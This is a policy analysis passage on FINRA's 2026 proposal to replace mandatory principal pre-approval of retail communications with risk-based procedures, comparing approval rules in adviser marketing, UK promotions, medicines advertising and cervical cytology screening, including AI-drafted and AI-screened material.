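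A critic could object that this makes misleading messages too easy to excuse. Under the current rule, a principal signs off on each promotional message, so a false promise about withdrawals is that person's mistake. With a screen, the principal can point to a sensible procedure and treat the same false promise as an error the procedure was expected to let through. The firm's liability partly answers this objection. It remains liable for every misleading message, however reasonable its procedures, so it still has a reason to look for the faults its screen misses.

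That reason would weaken if FINRA protected firms whose software fails. Arroyave proposes a good-faith safe harbour for firms that carefully vetted and monitored a vendor's tool, but whose tool still failed to capture messages. The proposal doesn't cover automated reviewers. If FINRA extended it to them, a firm might escape discipline for the ten unread drafts by showing that it had tested the screen. The vendor wouldn't answer to FINRA for the drafts either, because FINRA doesn't regulate it.

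## Prior approval in other regulated fields

Regulators in other fields have also had to choose between requiring a person to check each item and supervising whatever produces it. Their rules range from requiring no advance check to limiting how much one person may check in a day.

| Field | Who approves | What they approve | When | What happens as volume grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US investment advisers | Whoever the firm's procedures name, if anyone | Whatever the procedures cover | The firm decides | The firm can sample or approve templates |
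| UK promotions by unauthorised businesses | An authorised firm with special permission | Each promotion | Before use, with monitoring afterwards | No cap; the approver can charge more or decline |
| UK medicines advertising | A named doctor or pharmacist | The final form of each item | Before use, and again within two years | No cap; some combinations need no separate certificate |
| US medicines advertising | Usually nobody outside the company | Nothing; the company submits a copy | At first use | The company carries on, and the regulator has more to read |
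| US cervical cytology | A trained screener | Each slide | Before the laboratory reports the result | The laboratory hires screeners or patients wait |

### The review that the SEC dropped for investment advisers

In November 2019 the SEC, which directly oversees larger investment advisers, proposed that a designated employee review and approve an adviser's advertisements before use. The final Marketing Rule of December 2020 does not include this requirement, as ACA Global's *SEC Adopts New Marketing Rule for Investment Advisers* notes.

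The SEC reasoned that advisers already had to run compliance programmes and could fit them to their own advertising. It listed advance review, risk-based sampling and pre-approved templates as possible methods, so advisers can still choose pre-approval. InvestmentNews' *SEC approves rule to allow testimonials in advertising* reports that the advisers' trade association welcomed the change. Mondaq's *SEC adopts amendments to investment adviser marketing rule* reports that Commissioner Elad Roisman praised the SEC for removing a "one-size-fits-all" requirement.

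Commissioners Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw voted for the rule but objected that it did not require review before use, in a statement titled *Investment Adviser Marketing* (SEC, 2020). They considered such review the most logical way to keep misleading advertisements from clients, and they cited FINRA's rule as proof that firms could manage it. In response to the complaint about cost, they argued that the burden would have been much smaller under the final rule because firms would have had far fewer items to review. The 2019 proposal had counted a message to a single person as an advertisement, but the final rule left out most one-to-one messages and anything meant only to keep existing clients.

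Their best evidence came from SEC examiners. A month before the vote, examiners had reported that some advisers skipped steps in their own written procedures, including the review of advertising. In 2017, they had described advisers that had no procedure for approving advertisements before publication, or had one that nobody followed. Neither report gives the share of advisers with these faults, but both weaken the SEC's reasoning, because a rule that relies on a firm's own procedures protects investors only if the firm follows them.

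In April 2024 the SEC's examination staff reported similar problems under the new rule. Some marketing procedures consisted only of general statements, existed only informally, or didn't cover websites and social media, and some advertisements contained untrue or unsupported claims. The staff again didn't report how often these problems occurred, so their findings can't show whether compulsory review would have led to fewer of them.

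FINRA gives closer alignment with the adviser rules as one reason for its 2026 proposal, but advisers and brokers are only partly comparable. An adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to serve their interests, and usually charges a percentage of the money it manages. A broker often earns a commission on each sale, so a misleading advertisement can bring in money sooner. Advisers don't file their advertisements with the SEC, so there is no comparable figure for FINRA's finding that 10% of communications filed after first use were noncompliant. And because advisers never had a federal pre-approval duty, their record can't show the effect of removing one.

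The comparison works better for the many firms that are both brokers and advisers. Their customers may not know which rules govern an email, and it's hard to see why two similar emails from one firm should fall under different rules. But that is equally a reason to make advisers pre-approve their advertisements, as Lee and Crenshaw wanted.

### UK financial promotions and the licensed approver

In Britain, a business without authorisation generally can't promote an investment unless an authorised firm has approved the promotion. The approver is therefore an outside firm, whereas a principal works for the firm whose advertisement needs approval. An authorised firm can issue its own promotions without outside approval, so this regime wouldn't require anyone outside a brokerage to review its emails.

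Until February 2024, almost any authorised firm could approve promotions for others. Firms now need specific permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a requirement that Actuarial Post's *FCA steps up action against misleading financial adverts* calls the Section 21 Gateway. The FCA can refuse a firm that lacks expertise in the product. The approver must also monitor the promotion for as long as it is in use, check with the client that nothing material has changed, and withdraw approval if the promotion stops complying. An approval under Rule 2210 has no expiry date. If the bond fund cut its buybacks from four a year to two, a British approver's duties would expressly cover the outdated advertisement, whereas a principal would have to catch it through the firm's general supervision.

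The approver is not fully independent, because the client usually pays for the approval. An approver that refuses too many promotions may lose business to a less strict competitor. The FCA's power to withdraw an approver's permission works against this pressure.

Authorised firms amended or withdrew 19,766 promotions in 2024 after the FCA intervened, nearly double the 10,008 in 2023 (FCA, *Financial promotions data 2024*, 2025). The FCA also restricted 20 firms' ability to communicate or approve promotions, 18 of them by agreement.

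Much of the increase came from one firm. The financial news service FIN reports that the firm withdrew 6,792 promotions, many of them old ones removed as a precaution. Without that firm, the 2024 total would be 12,974, or 30% more than in 2023. Claims management companies, which seek compensation for customers over matters such as car finance, accounted for 9,197 of the promotions, though this figure may overlap with that firm's. The total is a poor measure of how well approvers screen investment promotions, because it includes firms' own advertising and depends on how many promotions the FCA chose to challenge. It also has no denominator, so nobody can calculate a fault rate from it.

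### Medicines advertising in Britain and the United States

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) publishes a code with the most exact approval rule of the group. Under ABPI (2024), a company can't issue promotional material until one person has certified its final form, "to which no subsequent amendments will be made". That person must be a doctor or pharmacist registered in the UK (or a dentist, for dental products) and can't have drawn up the material. The company gives the names of its signatories in advance to the medicines regulator and to the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA), which administers the code.

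The signatory certifies that they have examined the final form and believe it complies with the rules, is consistent with the medicine's licence, and presents the facts fairly and truthfully. Material still in use needs a new certificate at least every two years. A signatory who certified material without reading it would be making a false statement, whereas Rule 2210 only requires a principal to approve. The code doesn't set a minimum reading time or a daily limit, so an overloaded signatory could still skim.

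The code also covers how to approve content that changes from one reader to the next, which Rule 2210 leaves open. Each part of a website or other dynamic content must comply on its own, and the signatory must consider what may appear around it, but the company doesn't need a certificate for every arrangement. This approach works well for a model that assembles approved paragraphs but poorly for one that writes new sentences for each reader, because the signatory would have no final form to examine until the reader asked something.

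In guidance last revised in June 2025, the PMCPA (2025) advises companies that AI alone can't fulfil requirements such as certification, and that using it doesn't relieve them of responsibility. Software may therefore help a signatory but can't replace one. If a complaint involves AI, the panel that hears it may consider how the company governed the technology. The rule could change, since the PMCPA (2026) expects most work on any code update to take place in 2027.

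British companies can't advertise prescription medicines to the public. Most of their promotional material goes to health professionals, who are better able to recognise a doubtful claim than retail investors are. So even if the code works well for health professionals, it might work less well for fund advertisements.

American companies can advertise prescription medicines to the public, mostly without prior approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They must submit each item when they first use it, according to the FDA's *Advertising & Promotional Labeling Questions and Answers*. Rule 2210 would work in much the same way if firms had to file every communication with FINRA but didn't need a principal's approval. Companies often have their own medical and legal staff review material first, but the submission rule doesn't require this.

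The FDA does require earlier submission when the evidence for a medicine is less settled. Accelerated approval lets a medicine reach patients on early signs of benefit. Companies must submit promotional material for the first 120 days on the market while the agency is still reviewing the medicine. After that, they must submit material at least 30 days before use, according to the FDA's *Submitting biologics advertising promotional labeling*. Any company can also volunteer its main launch materials for comment. According to the FDA's *Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) Metrics*, the agency aims to complete these reviews within 45 days but misses that goal in some complex cases. Most market commentary would be out of date if brokerage firms had to wait that long to send it.

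Advance comments help only if the company acts on them. *Don't Stop Me Now* (2026), a note by the law firm AGG on recent FDA enforcement letters, reports that the agency cited concerns it had already raised but companies hadn't addressed in their materials.

As of March 2026, the FDA had no guidance on AI in drug promotion, according to Jason Cober, a former official in its promotion office, whose conference remarks are quoted in *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026). At the same conference, the consultant Virginia Foley described companies as "drowning" in personalized emails, videos and other promotional material while their regulatory budgets stayed flat. Foley proposed building messages from small, reusable units of compliant text. The FDA's review system doesn't slow these companies down, but it leaves the agency with more material to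 check after people have seen it. The FDA announced in 2025 that it would use AI tools to review drug advertisements, and AGG suggests that these tools may explain the rapid series of letters in 2026.

### A legal limit on cervical slides

Cervical cytology is the only one of these fields where the law limits the reviewer's workload. A screener (a cytotechnologist or cytologist) examines cells from a patient's cervix for early signs of cancer. Most slides are normal. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025) counted 93.5% of a week's worth of cases at a large American laboratory as negative. Suspicious slides go to a pathologist, but a screener can usually clear a negative one alone. Like a principal, a screener approves nearly everything, and the dangerous mistake is approving something that should have been flagged.

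Congress tightened the law in 1988, after newspapers reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide and let them rush. Federal rules now allow a screener to examine a maximum of 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which leaves 4.8 minutes per slide. The maximum is proportionately lower for part-time screeners and covers every laboratory where a person works. Within it, a supervisor sets each screener's individual limit from their results and reassesses it at least every six months. Under the regulation, as quoted in Roberson's (2012) comment to a federal advisory committee, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

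New York has set a stricter limit than the federal 100 slides. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) sets the limit at 80 cervical slides, or six minutes each, and lets a laboratory director raise it to 96 for an accurate and experienced screener. In August 2026 the department proposed adopting the federal limit.

Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides that screeners have called negative. Some of these are chosen at random and others come from patients at higher risk. The laboratory holds the results of the selected cases until the re-examination is complete. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed counting these slides towards the second reader's daily limit, which would stop a laboratory from adding them to a full day's work.

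### What the evidence on slides supports

Reading slides faster seems to cause more misses. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research in which cytotechnologists' time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. Over an eight-hour day, the slower pace allows 96 slides and the faster one 130, so the federal cap is close to the slower pace. The research doesn't show that the cap reduced errors, since it didn't compare laboratories with and without one.

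Even with a cap, screening misses many abnormal cases. The review *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* reports catch rates from about 30% to 87% in published studies. Some of those misses weren't the screener's fault, because the abnormal cells never reached the slide.

Compulsory second review has a poor record in at least some places. Gill (2012), in another comment to the advisory committee, describes a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 tests in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. If the tests were evenly divided, each cytotechnologist had about 3,100. If only one negative slide in 1,000 was really abnormal, a careful second reader would find no errors for a given screener only about 5% of the time, yet this laboratory found none for about half of its screeners. The screeners may have been exceptionally accurate, but Gill believes the second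 readers were missing errors too.

*Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that British laboratories gave every negative or inadequate slide a second look of about 60 seconds. Advisers preferred this to re-examining 10% of slides at normal speed because research had found it as good at preventing false negatives. For 100 slides, the quick look takes 100 minutes, while re-examining ten at five minutes each takes 50. At least two Welsh laboratories also added known positive slides to test the second readers. A brokerage firm could test its reviewers the same way with faulty drafts.

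This is some evidence for skimming everything rather than reading a few items fully, though it concerns a second look at slides that someone had already read properly. A trained reader may also notice an odd-looking cell more easily than a missing warning in an email.

### How AI has loosened the cap

Laboratories now use software that finds suspicious cells and shows them to the screener. Hologic's Genius system scans a slide with up to 100,000 cells and displays a gallery of about 30 images, with more available on request. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* requires users to view the whole gallery before giving a result. Hologic keeps the algorithm locked after authorization, so it doesn't change with use. A person still decides every case, usually without looking at most of the cells.

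Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) reports a four-laboratory trial in which teams caught 74.0% of the most serious abnormalities by microscope and 81.5% with the AI. With the AI, they also wrongly placed 5.2% of the other slides in that category, up from 2.8%. Results differed greatly between laboratories. For low-grade abnormalities or worse, one laboratory's catch rate rose from 72.6% to 89.7% with the AI, while another's fell from 93.1% to 85.9%. More than a third of the trial's slides were abnormal, so catch rates may be lower in ordinary work, where abnormalities are rare.

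Because the software narrows the search, regulators count an AI-guided review as half a slide, which raises the limit to 200 cases a day, or 2.4 minutes each, according to Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*. In the study by Murphy and colleagues, two of whom worked for Hologic, cytologists took about 65 seconds per case. At that speed a screener could reach the limit in 3.6 hours, so the cap no longer does much to slow screening.

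Workloads have risen accordingly. In *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), one of them from Hologic, found that daily cases per cytologist at the same laboratory rose from 74.5 to 94.7 after it adopted the system. Six of the eight screeners they followed individually averaged more than 100 cases a day. The laboratory also reported slightly more abnormalities than before, which is encouraging, but the researchers didn't check the results against biopsies, so some of the extra abnormalities could be false alarms.

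### Whether a cap could work for principals

A cap on approvals would be easier to enforce than the present rule, because an examiner could count approvals in the log instead of having to find out whether a principal read each draft. Cigna's busiest doctor and GMAC's robo-signer would both have exceeded any plausible limit.

It would also be easier to justify than the cap on slides, because delaying a brokerage firm's advertisement by two days does less harm than a laboratory delay that may make a patient wait longer to learn that she needs treatment.

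The unit for a review limit is harder to choose for drafts than for slides, which are roughly alike. A draft may be a 100-word email or a 40-page brochure, and a limit on the number of drafts would encourage firms to combine short ones. A limit on words would work better. At 240 words a minute, a principal can read 40,000 words in a little under three hours, which leaves about half of a six-hour reviewing day for checking prospectuses and resolving disagreements with marketing. FINRA would still have to decide how to count 5,000 variants of one advertisement. Counting only the words that differ would be reasonable if the variants differ only in names and balances, but not if the model selects which risks to mention, because a principal has to read the whole message to notice what is missing.

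FINRA could also copy the individual limits. A principal who caught 27 of 30 planted faults might keep the full allowance, while one who caught 12 would have it reduced until the results improved. The cytology rule judges screeners mainly by second readings, but Gill's example suggests that planted faults would be a safer test.

A compulsory second reading of 10% might find more faults in advertisements than in slides, because faults appear to be more common in advertisements. If a firm approved 300 communications a month and a tenth were noncompliant, as in FINRA's filings, a second principal who read 30 at random would expect to find about three noncompliant ones. The chance that the sample contained none would be 4%, so several months in a row with no faults found would be a reason to test the second reader.

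But a cap only helps when reviewers have too much to read. Reviewers at MetLife Securities and Great Point Capital approved faulty items even though their workloads were manageable, so neither firm would have come near a sensible cap. Most firms that file with FINRA probably wouldn't either, since a typical one files only a few communications a year.

Pressure to relax the limit would probably start soon at firms that reach it. Cytology laboratories are short of staff, and AI-guided review has already doubled the number of cases a screener may read. Brokerage firms would presumably ask for a similar increase when software highlights doubtful sentences for a principal. FINRA could grant it firm by firm, to those whose principals catch at least as many planted faults with the software as without it. An industry-wide average wouldn't be enough, since one of the four laboratories in Hologic's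 trial did worse with the AI.

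## FINRA's 2026 proposal to end mandatory pre-approval

In Notice 26-14, published on 9 July 2026, FINRA asked for comments on a proposal to replace mandatory pre-approval with procedures that each brokerage firm would write for itself. Firms could then choose which drafts a principal has to read, so a daily cap on approvals would matter much less. *Modernizing Supervision and Review of Retail Communications* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the proposal one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernize the review of broker-dealer communications.

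The proposal grew out of a general review of FINRA's rules. FINRA asked for suggestions in March and April 2025, and the notice cites 26 letters that raised recommendations or concerns about Rule 2210. Nearly all came from firms, trade groups and their advisers, and only one came from a group that represents investors, the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA, 2025). FINRA cites the letters as examples, so there may be others. The large share of industry letters may help explain why the notice covers the burden of pre-approval in more detail than its benefits.

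### What a firm would have to do

A firm would need written procedures, suited to its business, size and structure, that determine which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use. The procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that communications meet the content standards. A firm could still require pre-approval of all retail communications, and FINRA accepts that some may find this cheaper than building a risk-based system. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) is therefore right to describe the change as the end of a "prescriptive requirement".

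A firm that doesn't review everything before use would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up to check that staff comply. These conditions resemble the ones for correspondence and have the same gap, because a language model can't take staff training. The firm would also have to keep evidence that it carried out its procedures and show it to FINRA on request. This could improve on today's approval log, which proves only that someone clicked to approve, because a firm that relied on sampling would need to prove that someone had read the samples.

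FINRA describes the new standard as substantially similar to the one for institutional communications, with risk factors added. Investors have reason to worry about this. Firms can decide how to review messages to banks and pension plans because those recipients can usually check claims themselves, but a retired couple reading about a bond fund may be unable to. The added factors would have to make up for that difference, yet they are only considerations for a firm to weigh and don't specify which communications it must read.

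The notice is also unclear about how much a principal must read after messages go out. FINRA writes that firms would need procedures "for the review of retail communications by an appropriately qualified principal", which could mean that a principal must eventually review every message. Elsewhere, it expects firms to benefit from "reduced principal review time". If principals had to read everything within a month, firms would send messages sooner but save no reading time. *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* asks FINRA to say whether documented sampling would be enough.

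### The eight factors

FINRA would list eight factors in supplementary material to Rule 2210. The email promoting a bond fund to 40,000 customers shows how a firm might apply them.

| Factor | The bond fund email |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's familiarity with it | Fairly complex, because the fund buys back shares only four times a year |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, including paid endorsers | A language model wrote it and a marketing employee prompted it |
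| Whether it makes a recommendation or promotes a product or service | It promotes the fund |
| Whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or other third party | Yes, if another company offers the fund |
| Whether it appears tailored to a specific audience or individual | Only if the model rewrites it for different customers |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | Depends on the draft |
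| Medium and distribution method | Mass email |
| History of concerns about the firm's or its staff's communications | None yet, if the model is new |

FINRA gives the factors no weights, and it isn't always obvious whether a factor raises or lowers risk. Tailoring could make a message safer by matching the product to the customer, or riskier by making it more persuasive and producing versions that nobody compares. A clean history is reassuring when an employee has written good drafts for ten years, but it means very little for a model installed last week. History can also mislead a firm that stops reading a category of messages, because its reviews will then find fewer problems there and the category will look safer.

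The preparer's qualifications are the hardest factor to apply to AI drafts. ICFDT, which supports the proposal, wants FINRA to confirm that this factor refers to the "reviewer of record". That would be circular, because the factors are supposed to help decide whether a message needs a reviewer before use. FINRA suggests that, for AI-generated messages, a firm may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. This works better because it at least directs attention to whether anyone competent has tested the tool.

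The list omits the number of recipients. "Distribution method" might cover it, but an email to 30 people and an email to 40,000 use the same method. The list also omits how easily a customer could undo a decision prompted by a faulty message. Someone who bought an exchange-listed share can usually sell it the same day, whereas a customer of the bond fund may have to wait three months. The list also leaves out the drafting model's measured fault rate and the catch rate of whoever checks its work. The list isn't exhaustive, so a careful firm could add all of these, and FINRA has asked commenters what is missing.

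### What changes and what stays

The proposal would delete the three existing exceptions to pre-approval, including the one for interactive forums, because a single flexible standard would make them unnecessary. FINRA says the line between static and interactive content has blurred. For example, only the author can change a social media post, but others can comment on it and share it in real time. FINRA also argues that a paid influencer who lacks qualifications or has a conflict of interest is a risk whether the content is static or interactive.

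Both points are persuasive, and under the change, pre-approval would no longer depend on whether a chatbot counts as an interactive forum. But FINRA could remove the distinction without ending mandatory pre-approval. For instance, it could require pre-approval only when the firm has the text before its audience does. A principal would then have to approve a prepared post in advance, even if people could comment on it, but not a live reply.

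A qualified principal would still have to review retail research reports before first use, though the rule would impose this by requiring firms to have procedures for that review. A supervisory analyst could still do the review. Firms could also keep using communications that another firm had filed with FINRA, on much the same terms as now.

A footnote preserves another duty, which matters more for AI drafts, by still requiring a principal to approve a communication before the firm files it with FINRA. Firms generally file fund advertising within ten business days after first use, so a principal would still have to approve each advertisement but could do so up to ten business days after customers received it. The proposal would have the largest effect on promotional messages that firms don't file, such as an established broker's email urging people to open an account.

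The proposal would keep the general ban on misleading claims but delete most of the specific rules for retail communications that recommend securities. FINRA nonetheless writes in the same notice that the substantive content standards would not change. The specific rules now require a reasonable basis for the recommendation and disclosure of certain conflicts, such as a financial interest held by the person who prepared the message. A shorter provision would require references to past recommendations to be fair and balanced, and FINRA would rely on the general standards for the rest. Omitting some conflicts would still make a message misleading, but a reviewer or screening program would no longer have a specific disclosure to check for.

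The proposal would loosen one filing requirement and tighten another. Firms could file fund rankings and comparisons after first use, ending a wait for FINRA's review that averaged 17 business days in 2025. For new firms, the year of advance filing would begin with their first filing instead of the date they joined. Half of the new firms that filed did so at least 114 business days after joining, when nearly half of their year had passed. Starting the year later would give FINRA longer to review the group with by far the worst compliance record. FINRA would need to keep firms from postponing the start by never filing, since only 45% of new members filed anything under this requirement between 2023 and 2025.

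### Whether FINRA's argument holds

FINRA reasons that pre-approval is hard to apply to AI output, that messages differ in risk, and that principals' time is better spent on the riskier ones. Firms would remain fully responsible for everything they send. FINRA therefore does not expect "any material loss of investor protections".

Principals can't approve an AI chatbot's replies in advance, because the replies don't exist yet. This problem hardly arises for a planned campaign, where everyone involved knows that an email promoting a fund to 40,000 people needs approval. The chatbot problem would justify an exception for replies composed in real time, which is much narrower than what FINRA proposes. Firms would also still have to classify their messages under the proposal, though a mistake would matter less. They would have to count recipients, because correspondence would remain a separate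 category, and decide whether a message promotes something, because that is one of the eight factors.

FINRA adds that commenters and others consider mandatory approval "incongruous" with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve communications. The current rule prevents software only from giving the final approval. Whether that is a defect depends on how many faulty drafts the software misses, and the notice has no figures on this.

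Mannello, who approves advertising at Osaic, writes that the current rule often requires the same level of review for messages with very different risks. But the rule already exempts messages that neither recommend nor promote anything, so the force of this objection depends on how much risk varies among promotional messages. An invitation to open an account is presumably safer than a brochure for a complex note.

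FINRA's published data give firms little help with this sorting. The data support extra scrutiny of new firms, but fund rankings were noncompliant only slightly more often than other fund material. FINRA includes rankings in its list of factors, yet describes them as "generally lower risk" when it explains the filing change. A firm could still reasonably review rankings with extra care, since a compliance rate doesn't measure how much harm each violation does.

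The argument about principals' time is easier to test with numbers. Suppose two principals have 720 minutes a day between them to review 240 promotional drafts. Sixty of the drafts are high-risk, and 10% of those are faulty. Of the other 180, 1% are faulty. The earlier illustrative curve for catch rates gives these results:

| Minutes per high-risk draft | Minutes per low-risk draft | Total minutes | Faulty drafts released per day |
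|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 720 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 720 | 2.8 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 270 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 180 | 5.2 |

On these assumptions, FINRA is right that principals can do more good by concentrating on the riskier drafts. The firm could cut total review time by more than 60% without releasing more faulty drafts if it spent four and a half minutes on each high-risk draft instead of three. But the proposal wouldn't require it to spend that extra time. FINRA expects firms both to direct more effort to risky messages and to save money, and a firm that cut review without spending more time on risky drafts would release more faulty drafts than before.

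The gain also depends on sorting the drafts correctly. If about 3% of the supposedly low-risk drafts were faulty, spending all 720 minutes on the high-risk ones would be no better than reading every draft for three minutes. A firm whose principal already has time to read every draft properly would gain nothing, because skipping the low-risk drafts would remove a check without improving the review of the high-risk ones. Many firms that file only a few communications a year are probably in that position.

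The point about responsibility is accurate but doesn't support FINRA's conclusion, because firms are already fully responsible for their messages and that can't make up for removing a check. The proposal would also change how FINRA proves a violation. Today, a firm breaks the rule simply by sending a promotional email without the required approval. Under the proposal, FINRA would have to show that the message was noncompliant, that the firm's procedures were unreasonable or that the firm didn't follow them. M1 Finance, which reviewed none of its influencers' posts, would presumably still have been disciplined, but a firm that classed such posts as low-risk and read a few of them might not be.

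FINRA concedes that the change may reduce oversight of some communications. Whether the loss would be material depends on how many faulty drafts principals now stop, which the notice doesn't measure. FINRA's filing data cover only drafts that a principal had already approved. If 1% of 10,000 low-risk drafts are faulty and principals catch 80% of those, ending review would let 80 more faulty messages reach investors. If principals catch 5%, it would let through only five more. An increase of 80 would be hard to dismiss as immaterial, while an increase of five would suggest that the current rule takes a lot of work for what it achieves.

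The notice doesn't estimate the savings in money or hours. FINRA expects firms to face initial costs for writing the procedures, and it expects the cost per message to fall as volume rises. It warns that smaller firms may struggle to put the system in place, and it asks commenters for data on all of these points.

FINRA could also collect data itself. It could ask a sample of firms how many drafts their principals refused or corrected last year, and why. Or it could run a pilot of risk-based approval, in which some firms use the new standard while similar firms keep the old one. Reviewers could then grade samples of communications from both groups without knowing which group sent them. FINRA ran a six-month pilot before adopting a program that lets firms resubmit corrected communications without another fee, and in 2024 it began a three-year pilot of remote inspections.

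### One campaign under both rules

Suppose a firm uses a model to tailor an advertisement for the bond fund to each of 5,000 customers. In the 500 versions for customers who have mentioned a large upcoming expense, the model adds a promise that they can withdraw their money whenever they need it.

Under the current rule, the firm might classify every version as correspondence and avoid pre-approval. If each version instead needs its own approval, two principals spending ten minutes on each would need about 69 working days to read them all. The firm would probably send everyone the same advertisement or have its principals skim the versions.

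A cautious firm could do better under the proposal. The campaign promotes a fairly complicated product through tailored mass emails, so several of the factors favour review before use. The firm's procedures might require a principal to approve the model's instructions and read 30 versions chosen at random, which takes five hours. The sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one false promise. If the principal catches 80% of false promises and the misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one is about 92%. The current rule doesn't let the firm approve the campaign this way if the versions count separately, even though doing so is probably safer than hurrying through all 5,000.

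A less careful firm might class all emails from its model as low-risk because earlier ones had caused no complaints, and send the campaign without anyone reading it. Since this is fund advertising, a principal would have to approve it before the firm filed it, but that could happen as late as two weeks after the emails went out. By then some customers might have moved money they will need before the next buyback. FINRA could argue that the procedures were unreasonable, but probably only after it examined the firm or received a complaint.

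The filing duty would also bring back the problem of counting versions. If the firm had to file all 5,000 versions separately, two principals would have ten working days to approve them, or less than a minute and a half for each. FINRA would therefore have to say how firms should count AI-written versions even if it ended mandatory pre-approval.

An established firm would not normally have to file the campaign if it promoted the firm's own brokerage accounts. The current rule would still require a principal to approve it before use, but under the proposal, the firm's procedures would determine whether and when a principal read any of it.

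### What commenters want

The letters from individual practitioners mostly support the change but ask FINRA to be more specific. Mannello's support carries some weight because approving advertising is his job. ICFDT, in a letter sent near the September deadline, argues that the current rule suits a firm that produces a countable number of separate pieces. That describes the problem well for high-volume firms, but most firms that file can still easily count their pieces. Collins asks for worked examples covering AI-assisted messages and approved templates. Gupta says the whole debate is "on the wrong axis" and wants firms to supervise the model instead of the message.

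Trade groups had asked for similar changes before FINRA wrote the notice. According to ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025), the Financial Services Institute urged FINRA to consider a risk-based approach to advertising reviews and approvals. It also wanted FINRA to stop applying its advertising rules to messages about investment advisory services, which firms that are both brokers and advisers must now review. In a July letter on workplace rules, SIFMA (2025) also called for FINRA to modernize Rule 2210.

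Investor advocates and state regulators raised their concerns in letters on other proposals, so their views on pre-approval must partly be inferred. In its June 2025 letter on FINRA's general review, PIABA supported "common-sense amendments" but urged FINRA to put stronger investor protection first. It also objected to entirely remote supervision. In July 2025, responding to a notice about modern workplaces, NASAA (2025) warned that firms could do harm by using technology they had not fully understood, vetted and tested, and gave false AI output as an example. That warning is relevant to the proposal, though it came a year earlier, because FINRA's eight factors don't mention testing.

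Both groups also opposed the separate change that lets firms show some projected returns. PIABA argued in July 2026 that projections are inherently misleading in most circumstances. Both groups would probably object to letting each firm decide what a principal reads, though neither discussed this in its letter on projections.

### Where the rulemaking stands

Notice 26-14 is only a request for comment, so principals must still approve promotional retail communications before use. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026. As of early December, FINRA does not appear to have filed the change with the SEC. FINRA's *Rule Filings* includes 2026 proposals on subjects such as binary options and a pause in a trading fee, but apparently none on pre-approval. The SEC approval that Almazora reported in October is for a different amendment to Rule 2210, which covers only projections and targeted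 returns.

FINRA can now revise the proposal, drop it or send it to the SEC. A smaller filing, made the day FINRA published Notice 26-14, suggests what the next steps might be. In it, FINRA asked the SEC to let firms make late allocations of bulk orders from investment advisers without a principal's approval. FINRA cited the "limited utility" of that approval in an automated environment, so its doubts about sign-off evidently extend beyond advertising. FINRA's Board of Governors authorized the filing, and FINRA will announce an effective date if the SEC approves it (FINRA, 2026). The public has 21 days after publication to comment.

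The SEC can approve a proposed rule, disapprove it or open proceedings to examine it further. In April 2026, it approved one FINRA change about two weeks after FINRA amended it (SEC, 2026). Disputed proposals take longer. The SEC published one in November 2014, got FINRA's consent to take more time and opened proceedings in February 2015. To approve the end of mandatory pre-approval, the SEC would have to find it consistent with a statute that requires FINRA's rules to protect investors. Opponents could therefore ask again how many faulty drafts principals now stop.

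The projections change took about eight months from publication of the filing to approval. At that pace, if FINRA filed the pre-approval change in January 2027, the SEC would decide around September, and firms would then wait for the effective date. FINRA might not file that soon. NASAA's (2026) letter on projections cites a 2017 request for comment and a narrower 2023 filing, so FINRA took more than nine years to get from its first request to the SEC's approval.
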